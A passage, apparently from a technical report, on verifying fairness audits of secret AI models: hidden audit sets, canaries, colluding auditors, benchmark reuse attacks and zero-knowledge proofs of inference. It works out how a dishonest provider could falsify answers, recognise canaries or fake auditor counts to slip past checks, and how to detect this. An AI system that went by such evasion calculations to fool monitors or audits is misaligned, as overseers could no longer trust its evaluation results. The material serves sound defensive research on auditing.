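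The same approach would work well against the lender that altered 176 of 7,012 answers to reduce its gap to 0.05. If the auditor could resubmit a random 118 of these applications as an ordinary customer, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. Unlike the error threshold, this check works even if the lender altered only the cases it was least sure about, and it doesn't penalise a lender that made its model fair for everyone. However, a regulator cannot easily invent customers with credit histories. It might have to ask real applicants what the lender decided and then submit their details through the official interface.

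### When the two channels differ for honest reasons

The calculation for the lender assumes that an honest provider gives identical answers in both channels, but AI products often don't. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI-generated shopping recommendations, found that companies' APIs and consumer interfaces differed in whether they displayed sources and in which websites they showed. *Sources of Truth* (2026), which examined the citations in AI answers about mental health, notes that a consumer product combines a model with other software. The study also could not confirm that each API provided the same model as the corresponding free product.

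The auditor therefore has to know how often the channels disagree without manipulation. If an honest lender's two channels disagreed on 2% of applications, a few contradictions among 118 would not prove manipulation. The auditor would need more than 500 comparisons to tell the dishonest lender from an honest one with a 5% risk of error in each direction. It would also need an independent estimate of the 2% rate, because a provider that controls both channels could blame any disagreement on technical differences.

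Access as an ordinary user also has practical limits. Websites try to block scraping, and *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) warns that researchers who use a site's undocumented interfaces may breach its terms of service, lose access or face legal consequences. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that scraped data may not be sufficient legal evidence. A regulator could ask the platform not to block its internet address, but that would reveal which visits came from the regulator. An auditor that cannot pass for a user could use cryptography to hide which of its questions count.

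## Simulated audits: hiding which queries count

An auditor with a private file of labelled cases hides the right answers from the provider but still shows it every question, so the provider knows exactly which answers it has to make fair. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol, R²esPIR, that also hides which questions count. The provider answers a large pool of questions, called the candidate set, and the auditor secretly reads the answers to a random subset.

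An auditor could try something similar without cryptography, by submitting 2,000 applications and privately deciding to count only 400. But it would then hold all 2,000 answers and have little reason to ignore most of them. The provider would also reveal five times as much about a model it may regard as a trade secret.

### The protocol step by step

1. The two sides agree on a candidate set, which may come from a public dataset or from the provider's own files. Either side can ask for additions or removals until the set represents the people the provider serves.
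2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest of the table, a commitment that prevents it from changing any answer later.
3. The auditor draws a random audit set from the candidates and reads those answers by private information retrieval, so the provider doesn't learn which ones it read.
4. The auditor calculates the demographic parity gap on the audit set and passes or fails the provider.

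Step 3 uses *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024), a retrieval method designed for databases in general. Suppose the provider arranges its 2,000 answers in a table with 45 rows and 45 columns, and the auditor wants the one in row 12, column 7. The auditor writes a selection vector, a list of 45 numbers with a 1 in seventh place and zeros elsewhere, and encrypts it. The provider multiplies its table by the encrypted list. The zeros cancel every column except the seventh, so the result is an encrypted copy of column 7. The auditor decrypts it and reads the answer in row 12.

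The encryption has to allow the provider to multiply and add numbers it cannot read. In symbols, the auditor sends

query = A·s + e + Δ·b

where b is the selection vector, A is a public table of random numbers, s is the auditor's secret key, e is a list of small random errors and Δ is a large scaling factor. To anyone without s, the query looks like random numbers. The provider multiplies it by its table of answers, D, and returns

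reply = (D·A)·s + D·e + Δ·(D·b)

The auditor already has D·A from the digest, so it can subtract the first term. Dividing by Δ and rounding removes the errors and leaves D·b, the seventh column. The provider has to use the whole table every time, because skipping a cell would show that the auditor didn't want it.

A dishonest provider could try to learn which answer the auditor wants by corrupting a few answers and waiting for a complaint. To prevent this, the auditor checks every reply against the digest. During setup, the auditor chooses a secret table C of zeros and ones and obtains the product Z = C·D, where D is the committed table, without revealing C. It then tests whether Z·query equals C·reply. Both sides equal C·D·query if the provider used D, and a wrong reply has practically no chance of passing. Tampering fails the test whichever answer the auditor wanted, so a complaint doesn't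 reveal the auditor's choice. After a failed test, the auditor must repeat the setup because the failure can reveal something about C.

Godinot and colleagues timed one reading, from encrypting the query to decrypting the reply. It took 1.09 milliseconds with a table of 128 KiB, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with a table of 8 GiB. At the faster rate, an audit of 400 questions would take less than half a second. These times exclude the setup and the work of running the model on every candidate, which for a large language model would probably take much longer than the retrieval. The auditor could avoid the candidate set by having the provider run its model on encrypted questions, but for a neural network this requires encrypted calculations at every layer.

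The protocol reveals more of the provider's answers than Godinot and colleagues suggest. They state that the auditor learns only the answers in its audit set, but each reply in VeriSimplePIR decrypts to a whole column, so the auditor can also read the other 44 cells. The table has 45 columns, so an auditor making 400 random readings could almost certainly read all 2,000 answers.

Much of the protection against tailored answers also comes from the order of the steps. Once the provider has fixed its answers to all the candidates, it can't adapt them to the audit set, even if the auditor announces which 400 it has drawn. Having the provider commit to each answer separately before a public random draw would therefore prevent tailoring too, and the provider would have to open only 400 commitments. Private retrieval also keeps the selection hidden from the provider afterwards, which matters if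 the auditor wants to reuse it.

### Canaries and a worked example

The provider can still falsify answers throughout the candidate set. To catch this, the auditor plants canaries in its audit set, inputs whose true answers it already knows from another source, such as the provider's public interface. If the provider alters m of N answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of finding at least one altered canary is:

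P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q·m/N)^k

The effectiveness q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. A provider that recognises one will answer it truthfully.

In the ordinary audit of 200 people from each group, the provider can hide a gap 0.01 above the limit by altering two answers. Five canaries with an effectiveness of 0.8 catch the provider about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the provider has to label 2,000 candidates, 1,000 from each group, and the auditor secretly reads 400. The provider can no longer aim exactly for the limit, because an unlucky draw might show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers it should alter to pass with probability 1 − δ:

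m = (gap − limit + √(2·ln(4/δ)/n)) · M

Here n is the number of people from the smaller group in the audit set, and M is the number in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.209. The provider alters (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or 220 after rounding up, and the same five canaries detect the changes about 37% of the time.

The example works only if the limit is above about 0.21, because the provider has to bring its gap to 0.209 below the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the provider could not meet this condition even by removing the gap completely.

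### How many answers the provider really has to change

Godinot and colleagues describe their result as the number of answers the provider must falsify, but they prove only that this number is enough. The provider may need far fewer changes, because the formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a conservative bound. Godinot and colleagues already reduce the number from 220 to 198 by accounting for the limited size of the candidate set.

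With only 10 changes, the provider reduces the gap in the candidate set to the limit and has roughly even odds of passing. The odds for other numbers of changes come from a normal approximation to the sampling error, using the largest error possible with 200 people per group.

| Answers changed out of 2,000 | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five canaries detect it |
|---|---|---|
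| 0 | About 41% | 0% |
| 10 | About 50% | 2% |
| 84 | About 95% | 16% |
| 198 (refined formula) | At least 95% | 34% |
| 220 (main formula) | At least 95% | 37% |

A provider that chose 84 changes would pass both checks about 80% of the time, compared with 98% in the ordinary audit. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise in detection from 2% to 37% suggests.

The increase in detection comes almost entirely from the safety margin the provider needs against an unlucky draw. The number of candidates contributes little, because detection depends on the share of answers altered, and 10 out of 2,000 is the same share as 2 out of 400. With a million candidates, the provider would have to falsify many more answers, but five canaries would be no more likely to find one.

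Honest providers need the same margin. In this example, a provider whose true gap is 0.01 below the limit would fail about 41% of the time. With a larger audit set, it would fail less often, but a dishonest provider would also need a smaller margin.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card customers who might default, the COMPAS criminal records, and HateDay, a collection of 81,000 tweets for detecting hate speech. The simulated auditor read half of each candidate set. The limit was half the model's real gap, and the provider wanted an 80% chance of passing. The table gives some of the results for 50 canaries of effectiveness 0.8.

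| Dataset and groups compared | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the detection rate in most cases, but this factor follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. In every case, the required safety margin was larger than the limit, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. The researchers then assumed that the provider would do its best and erase the entire gap. In the ordinary audit, the provider had to erase only half the gap, so it altered half as large a share of the answers. If the limit had been nine-tenths of the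 gap, the provider would have had to erase only a tenth of it in the ordinary audit, and the same method would have given a factor of about ten.

A provider that wanted only an 80% chance of passing would need fewer changes. For race in COMPAS, the normal approximation gives about 94 instead of 156. Fifty canaries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, not much more than the 68% in the ordinary audit.

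Detection on HateDay was weak with or without the protocol. The smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so each altered answer in that group has a large effect on the gap. The provider erases the gap by changing 26 of 36,450 answers, and the auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for an even chance of finding an altered answer. However, the original gap was only 0.008, which few regulators would object to.

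An auditor can improve its chance of detecting falsification by choosing its canaries from the group where the provider would need to change the fewest answers. If all 50 HateDay canaries came from the smaller group, the detection rate would rise from 2.8% to about 29%. A provider that expected this could alter answers in the larger group instead, but it would have to change more than 260 of them. Godinot and colleagues suggest a related improvement, making the provider label the smaller group first. They warn that the order of the requests must not reveal anything about the audit set.

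The calculations also assume that the auditor knows how the provider's real model would answer each canary. Godinot and colleagues mention crowdsourced labels as one way to get these answers, but the model's honest errors would then look like falsified answers, as they do with a private file. Their COMPAS models were wrong about a third of the time, so if 50 canaries were labelled with actual outcomes, an honest provider would contradict about 17 of them.

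### Reusing an audit set

If an auditor reuses its audit set, the provider can learn what is in it. Suppose the auditor reads the same 400 candidates every year and publishes the exact gap. If the provider changes one candidate's answer between two audits and the gap moves by 0.005, the provider knows that candidate is in the set. Canaries don't stay secret either, because an auditor has to reveal an altered canary to present it as evidence of cheating.

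Statisticians have studied the same problem with holdout sets, the hidden data that researchers use to test a finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated it with random data. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst looked for features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a model, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout set to choose the features, so it was no longer an independent test.

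Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, which releases as little information about the holdout set as possible. If a model scores about the same on the training and holdout data, the analyst receives only the training score. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the holdout score with random noise added, and one unit is deducted from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

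Competitions for AI models face the same risk. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, calculates live scores from one part of its test data and keeps the results on the rest secret until the contest ends. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they later acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

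How quickly a hidden test set becomes unreliable depends on how much each report reveals. The Ladder, a method for public leaderboards, announces a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best, so the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if developers compete on many criteria at once, the necessary size grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, although constant factors also matter.

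They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. In 95% of trials with feedback on several tasks, this entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. An audit that reports separate gaps for sex, race and age may therefore reveal more than one that gives a single verdict.

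These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a regulator would allow. Allouah and Duchi also cite a study of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use. A regulator can reduce the risk further by drawing a new random audit set each time and publishing a verdict instead of the exact gap.

### Questions the provider can recognise

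The provider can also identify canaries from its own records. If the auditor looked up their true answers through the public interface, the same applications may still be in the provider's logs. The provider could then answer truthfully for every candidate it had seen before and falsify only the others. The effectiveness q would fall to zero, and adding more canaries would not help. The auditor could instead collect past decisions from real customers, but the provider has records of those too. To hide the canaries, the auditor would have to make sure that the provider had already assessed many of the other candidates as well.

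Another approach prevents the provider from seeing the questions at all. *TRUCE* (2024) described several arrangements for "private benchmarking", which differ in whether the evaluator must trust the model's owner, the owner must trust the evaluator, or both rely on a third party. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues tested one such arrangement on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An ordinary test through the API would have shown Google every prompt. They instead ran the model on private safety prompts inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Both sides checked a signed description of the enclave's software before uploading anything, and the evaluators received only summary results.

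Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave keeps data secret unless the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer collude, or the software has a flaw. In their pilot, Google owned the model and also operated the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the manufacturer. A provider that can't read the questions can't tailor its answers to them, but it could still put a specially prepared model in the enclave.

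### Auditors who collude with the provider

Hiding the audit set doesn't help if a corrupt auditor chooses it early and passes it to the provider. In the example with 400 queries, two altered answers would then be enough again. Drawing the set only after the provider has fixed its answers removes this risk, but it doesn't protect the canaries, because the auditor has to know them beforehand.

A corrupt auditor can also falsify the results. Biswas and colleagues studied this in audits that many organisations carry out together, such as hospitals that each hold private patient records. The auditors don't share their questions. Each reports only how many people it asked about in each group and how many of them received a favourable decision, and the auditors calculate the gap between groups from the totals. Nobody can check whether an auditor asked the questions behind its counts.

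In one simulation, 20 honest auditors examined a language model with a true gap of −0.23, well outside the tolerance of 0.05. Two dishonest auditors who reported invented counts were enough to make the model pass. Standard statistical defences discard unusual reports, but an honest auditor may have unusual data, and discarding its report makes the audit less representative.

The proposed defence, Auditopus, divides the audit into rounds and compares each auditor's new report with its own earlier ones. A dishonest auditor in these simulations starts with neutral counts and adjusts them every round to bring the overall gap towards zero. For example, it might first report favourable decisions for 75 of 150 people in one group, and next for all 150. The second report is about 12 standard deviations from what the first would predict. Auditopus gives a report that deviates by S standard deviations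 a weight of 1/(1 + S)², with S capped at 8, so the second report counts for 1/81 of its original value.

Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Between 1 and 19 dishonest auditors worked alongside 20 honest ones. The unfair model passed 97% of the audits without a defence and 3% with Auditopus. Audits of models only slightly outside the tolerance were the hardest to protect, because a small error was enough to change the verdict. With 19 dishonest auditors, such a model still passed 20% of its audits.

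The attackers in these experiments were caught because they changed their reports. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade this kind of detector, but argue that such attackers could not react to the honest reports. That may not matter much to an auditor working with the provider, because the provider can measure the true gap itself and work out in advance what false counts would hide it.

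The scoring rule even gives such an attacker more weight than an honest auditor. Honest reports vary by chance, and the largest of the three deviations that Auditopus checks is typically about 1.3 standard deviations, which gives a weight of about 0.19. An auditor that reported the same extreme counts every round would have a weight of about 0.67 after ten rounds. Auditors sign their reports, so the others would know who sent the false counts, but they could not prove the counts were false without seeing the questions and answers behind them.

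## Cryptographic protocols: proving an audit result about a secret model

A corrupt auditor can invent results if nobody else can check the answers behind them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider calculates the audit result itself, and anyone can check the calculation while the model stays secret. The provider also can't choose its answers freely, because the proof ties them to weights it has already fixed with a commitment.

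For the lender, such an audit has five steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights.
2. The lender and the auditor agree on an audit function, such as "run the model on these 7,012 applications and check that the gap is at most 0.05". They write the model and the function as a long list of equations.
3. The lender runs the function on the committed weights and keeps every intermediate value.
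4. It produces a proof that these values satisfy all the equations and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the applications and the claimed result.

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) writes the statement to be proved as C(x, w) = y, where x is public, w is secret and y is the result. In the lender's audit, x contains the applications and the tolerance, w contains the weights and the intermediate values, and y is the verdict.

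### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach the prime. A neural network also uses decimals, division and functions such as the exponential, which the provider has to translate into this arithmetic.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lays out all the values of a calculation in a grid and imposes three kinds of rule on them. A rule can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, or the cells in a row to appear together in a fixed table.

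To remove decimals, the provider multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.347 becomes 347 and an input of 0.512 becomes 512. Their product, 177,664, is a thousand times too large, but the provider can't simply divide it within the proof. Instead, it supplies a rounded quotient b and a remainder r that satisfy

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

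where a is the number to be divided and c is the divisor. Here 2·177,664 + 1,000 = 2,000·178 + 328, so the rounded product is 178, which stands for 0.178. An earlier system always rounded down, which would give 177. Such small errors add up over many layers. On three image-recognition models, rounding to the nearest number instead of down raised accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

The proof must also limit the ranges of b and r, because a false answer can otherwise satisfy the equation by wrapping around the prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the provider must divide 10 by 3. The correct answer is 3 with a remainder of 1. But 37·3 = 111, which equals 10 modulo 101, so without a limit on the quotient the provider could claim that 10 divided by 3 is 37. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could use such overflows to pass off a decision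 tree that its declared training method would not have produced. They add range checks for every intermediate value.

Lookup tables handle functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as ReLU, a common function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The table lists every permitted input next to its correct output, and the provider proves that each pair it used appears in the table. The auditor has to build or check the table, because a provider that controlled it could substitute a different function.

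Greater precision requires larger tables, which increase proving time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured this for one training step on a single photograph with MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition network. When they raised the scale factor from 4,096 to 32,768, proving time rose from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, while the time to check the proof stayed at about 10 milliseconds.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

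Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a simple test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds lets an auditor check a product without recalculating it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims that the product is a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

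The auditor picks a random vector r, say (3, 5), and multiplies both sides by it:

B·r = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)

A·(B·r) = (1·45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379)

C·r = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 51·5) = (167, 384)

If C were correct, the last two results would be the same. The auditor would have missed this error only if the second number in r had been zero. For larger matrices, once every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry of C, at most one value of the remaining number can hide the error. So if the auditor draws the numbers in r at random modulo a prime p, an incorrect C passes with probability at most 1/p.

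The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The check takes three matrix-by-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications, less than a thousandth as many.

The auditor must choose r after the provider has fixed C. A provider that knew r would be (3, 5) could claim a second row of (48, 47), because 48·3 + 47·5 is also 379.

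In a zero-knowledge audit, the auditor can't do this arithmetic because it doesn't see the matrices. Instead, the provider proves the result through a related procedure called sumcheck. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how random numbers first reduce the claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a single sum, which has 4,096 terms for matrices of size 4,096. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial, and the auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current total. The auditor then replies with a random number, which sets the next total and halves the number of terms. After 12 rounds, one value from each matrix is left, and the provider proves that these values match its commitments. To defend a false total, the provider would have to send a false polynomial, which would almost certainly differ from the true one at the random point.

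The auditor doesn't have to be online for this. In many systems, the provider calculates the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't predict the hash before fixing its values, and anyone can later repeat the calculation. This turns the exchange into a single file that a regulator, a customer or a court can check.

### ZkAudit: from training data to audit result

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combined these techniques in a protocol called ZkAudit. Its first part proves how the provider trained the model. The provider commits to each training example, sorts the commitments into a fixed order and publishes them. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the examples in training, because a provider that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The provider trains the model and proves each step: the model's prediction, the error calculation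 and the resulting change to the weights. It then publishes these proofs with a commitment to the finished weights.

In the second part, an auditor sends the provider an audit function that takes the data and the weights as input. The provider runs it and publishes the output with a proof. The proof includes a hash of the weights, so the provider can't train one model and run the audit on another.

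The researchers priced four audits using the rental price of a cloud computer, $1.286 an hour:

| Audit | What the provider calculates | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly a recommender ranks one item compared with a random sample of others | Film ratings | $0.42 for a margin of 5 points, $10.59 for 1 point |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change when the provider trains the model again with one thing altered | Film ratings | $8,456 |
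| Copyright | Whether any training image resembles a rightsholder's work | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics on the groups to which the training examples belong | The same photographs | $108 |

The censorship audits used 600 and 14,979 sampled items, the sample sizes Hoeffding's inequality gives for 90% confidence. The counterfactual audit takes much more computation than these audits because the provider has to prove two complete training runs instead of only running a small model.

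These prices show that the computation is affordable for small models. But the demographic audit was run on data about flowers, which have no demographic groups, so it only indicates what such an audit would cost. It also measures the make-up of the training data rather than the model's decisions. An audit of the lender's demographic parity gap would use a different function that runs the model on each application and counts the approvals in each group.

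The costs of training are also estimates, because the researchers trained the models in full but did not generate all the proofs. The cheapest image model that came within one percentage point of normal accuracy would have cost $282. Higher precision is more expensive. At 328 seconds per photograph, proving one pass over their set of 15,557 skin images would take a single machine 59 days and cost about $1,800. The limited precision lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on the three image datasets.

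An auditor checking only whether a model is fair doesn't need the proof of training, because the audit function runs on the committed weights regardless of how the provider obtained them. The proof matters for questions about the training data, such as whether it includes copyrighted work. Proving training is also becoming practical for the kind of model a lender might use. Melissaris and colleagues proved the training of 100 boosted trees on records of about 30,000 credit card customers in 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower one. The two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. Because the proof is interactive, it convinces only the auditor who took part.

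ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). The published list of commitments also reveals the number of training examples. Some companies consider their architecture a trade secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes systems that hide the architecture too, but stronger privacy usually means the proof takes more computation.

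### Linking the audit to each customer's decision

The audit result applies to the committed weights, but the lender could still use other weights for its customers. To prevent this, the lender provides a proof of inference with each decision, which proves that it knows weights that match the published commitment and produce this answer for this application. The customer checks the proof against the same commitment that the auditor used. The lender can still update its model by publishing a new commitment and passing a new audit.

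The obstacle is the time it takes to prove every decision. FairProof, an earlier system that certifies individual decisions as fair, took almost four minutes per query for a network with 130 parameters. A highly optimised system took about nine minutes to prove one inference by ResNet-101, an image network with 42.5 million parameters. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) cites both figures to argue that few services could make their customers wait that long.

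### OATH: clients keep records and the auditor checks a sample

OATH moves the proofs out of the customer's way and reduces their number. It has three phases.

In the certification phase, the lender trains a model by any method and adjusts the cut-off for each group until the approval rates are close enough. It commits to the model, the cut-offs and test data of its choice, and proves that the gap in approval rates on these data is within the tolerance. A dishonest lender could choose data on which the gap is unusually small, but the last phase is designed to catch this.

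In the second phase, customers apply as usual. Each customer signs the application, and the lender signs its decision. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of the application, the decision and some random numbers. The auditor can't read the application from the hash, but the lender can no longer alter the record unnoticed. If there is a dispute, the signatures show who is responsible. This takes about a quarter of a second per customer, whatever the size of the model.

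The third phase is the audit. The lender commits to all its recorded decisions and proves, without revealing them, that the gap between the groups is within the tolerance. The auditor then draws ν decisions at random from each group. For each, the lender proves that the certified model produced it and that the record matches the customer's hash.

A small sample is enough because hiding a gap requires many false records. To change the measured gap by ε, the lender has to move the two approval rates by ε in total, and so falsify a share of at least ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. The chance of catching it is

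P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

To report a gap of 0.10 as 0.05, a lender would have to falsify at least 2.5% of the records in one group. With 182 checks per group, the auditor would catch the lender 99% of the time, whether it had ten thousand customers or ten million. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 checks per group, so a lender that shifts the gap by 0.01 has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. One passage of their paper gives this figure for 1,000 checks per group, but the chance under the formula is 0.7%.

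The audit phase took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a logistic regression model. For ResNet-101 and a million customers, certification and audit together would take an estimated 9.7 seconds of computing per customer, or about 112 days in total on a single machine. Proving all million decisions separately would take about 17 years.

The audit set consists of real customers' applications, so the lender can't recognise the auditor and give it special answers. But OATH protects customers only as a group. With 7,600 checks among a million customers, the auditor examines fewer than 1% of the decisions, so a lender that cheated a handful of people would probably go undetected.

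OATH also assumes that customers describe themselves truthfully, that nobody colludes, and that the lender can't invent customers. Without the last assumption, the lender could submit fictitious applications from women and approve them with the certified model, and the records would be valid. A regulator would also have to make sure that every real customer uses the protocol, because the audit doesn't cover applications that the lender handles outside it.

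### What proofs cost for large language models

ZkAudit and OATH handled models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters. Researchers have since applied cryptographic proofs to language models at least a thousand times larger. The figures in the table come from different hardware, input lengths and security settings, so they show the rough scale of the resources needed but don't support a ranking.

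| System and model | Parameters | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, MobileNet v2, one training step on one image | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.01 s | 9 kB |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B, one inference | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| zkLLMPoT, four models, 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB |

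The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). General-purpose tools, which accept many kinds of model, tend to be slower than systems designed for one type. One such tool, *ZKTorch* (2025), took 599 seconds to prove an inference by GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and 12 seconds to verify the proof. That was six times faster than the previous general-purpose tool.

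Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, specifically for audits. The auditor chooses the texts only after the provider has committed to the model. The provider then proves the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, on those texts. It doesn't have to prove any training, so a model with a long training run takes no longer to audit than one with a short run. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Committing to a model takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the provider can reuse the commitment in later audits.

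These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, rather than the measured time of one complete proof. The fairness audit that Liang and colleagues propose also differs from a demographic parity audit because it compares the model's loss on two sets of texts, such as texts about two groups of people. A model could predict both sets equally well and still recommend more loans for one group. To measure that difference in recommendations, the auditor would need a function that reads a decision from the model's output.

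*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof that covers a model's whole reply, including the choice of each word and where the reply ends. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At that rate, an audit of 7,012 requests of this length would cost about $450 and occupy one graphics processor for seven and a half days.

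However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. A commercial service that attached a proof to every answer could produce that many within hours. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference by Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. It processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each in about 220 seconds on one graphics processor, and each request's proof is about 19 MB. By default, the proof covers only the next token after the passage. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but it applies a looser test than checking whether the model would have chosen exactly that token.

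Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* why proving remains much slower than running a model. Proofs need exact arithmetic on large numbers, but AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic on short ones. The provider must also commit to every intermediate value, and these values take up far more memory than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model required about 2.9 terabytes in total, so the graphics processor had to handle it one layer at a time.

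A provider can avoid most of this overhead by accepting a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the values in a calculation, and the client checks them along a single path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12 milliseconds, with 3.4 MB of data. Allen and colleagues say such checks can detect a provider that runs a different model from the one it advertises. The checks don't yet protect against a provider that makes up the intermediate values, and each check discloses the weights along the path.

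### What a valid proof guarantees

Cryptographers call a proof system sound if a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Liang and colleagues put that chance below about 1 in 2¹²⁷ for zkLLMPoT, under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. This figure does not account for sampling error. If the audit set contains 7,012 applications, the proof establishes the exact gap on those applications, but the auditor still needs Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the gap among all applicants.

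The statement is about the rounded model, not the original. In Solberg's test of Qwen2.5-32B, the rounded model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, rounded versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so most of the differences probably don't affect the quality of the answers. But a small difference in approval rates could change the result of a fairness audit. The lender should therefore commit to the rounded model and use that same model for its customers.

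A sound proof doesn't establish where the data came from. A lender could invent a balanced set of past customers, commit to it and truthfully prove that it trained a model on that set. Even if the records described real customers, the commitment wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with them beforehand, a risk that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as records signed by a bank or a credit agency.

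A provider with influence over the choice of audit function can pick one that it will pass. For example, a lender might satisfy demographic parity but refuse many more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. The result of a copyright audit also depends on how it measures resemblance between two images. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate is evidence about one property and does not guarantee that a model is safe or fit for use in general.

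The software around the model also needs to be checked. Before the lender's model receives an application, other programs convert the form into numbers, and they could reduce every woman's recorded income by 10%. The proof would then correctly show the model's decision on the altered figures. OATH narrows this gap because the customer records the application as she sent it, and the lender has to prove its decision from that record. For other systems, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest separate proofs for the database query and the conversion program. Even then, the lender's staff could overrule the model's decision.

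A proof can also be perfectly valid when the lender knew the audit questions before it trained the model.

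## Tests of the protocols: why the provider must commit before the questions are drawn

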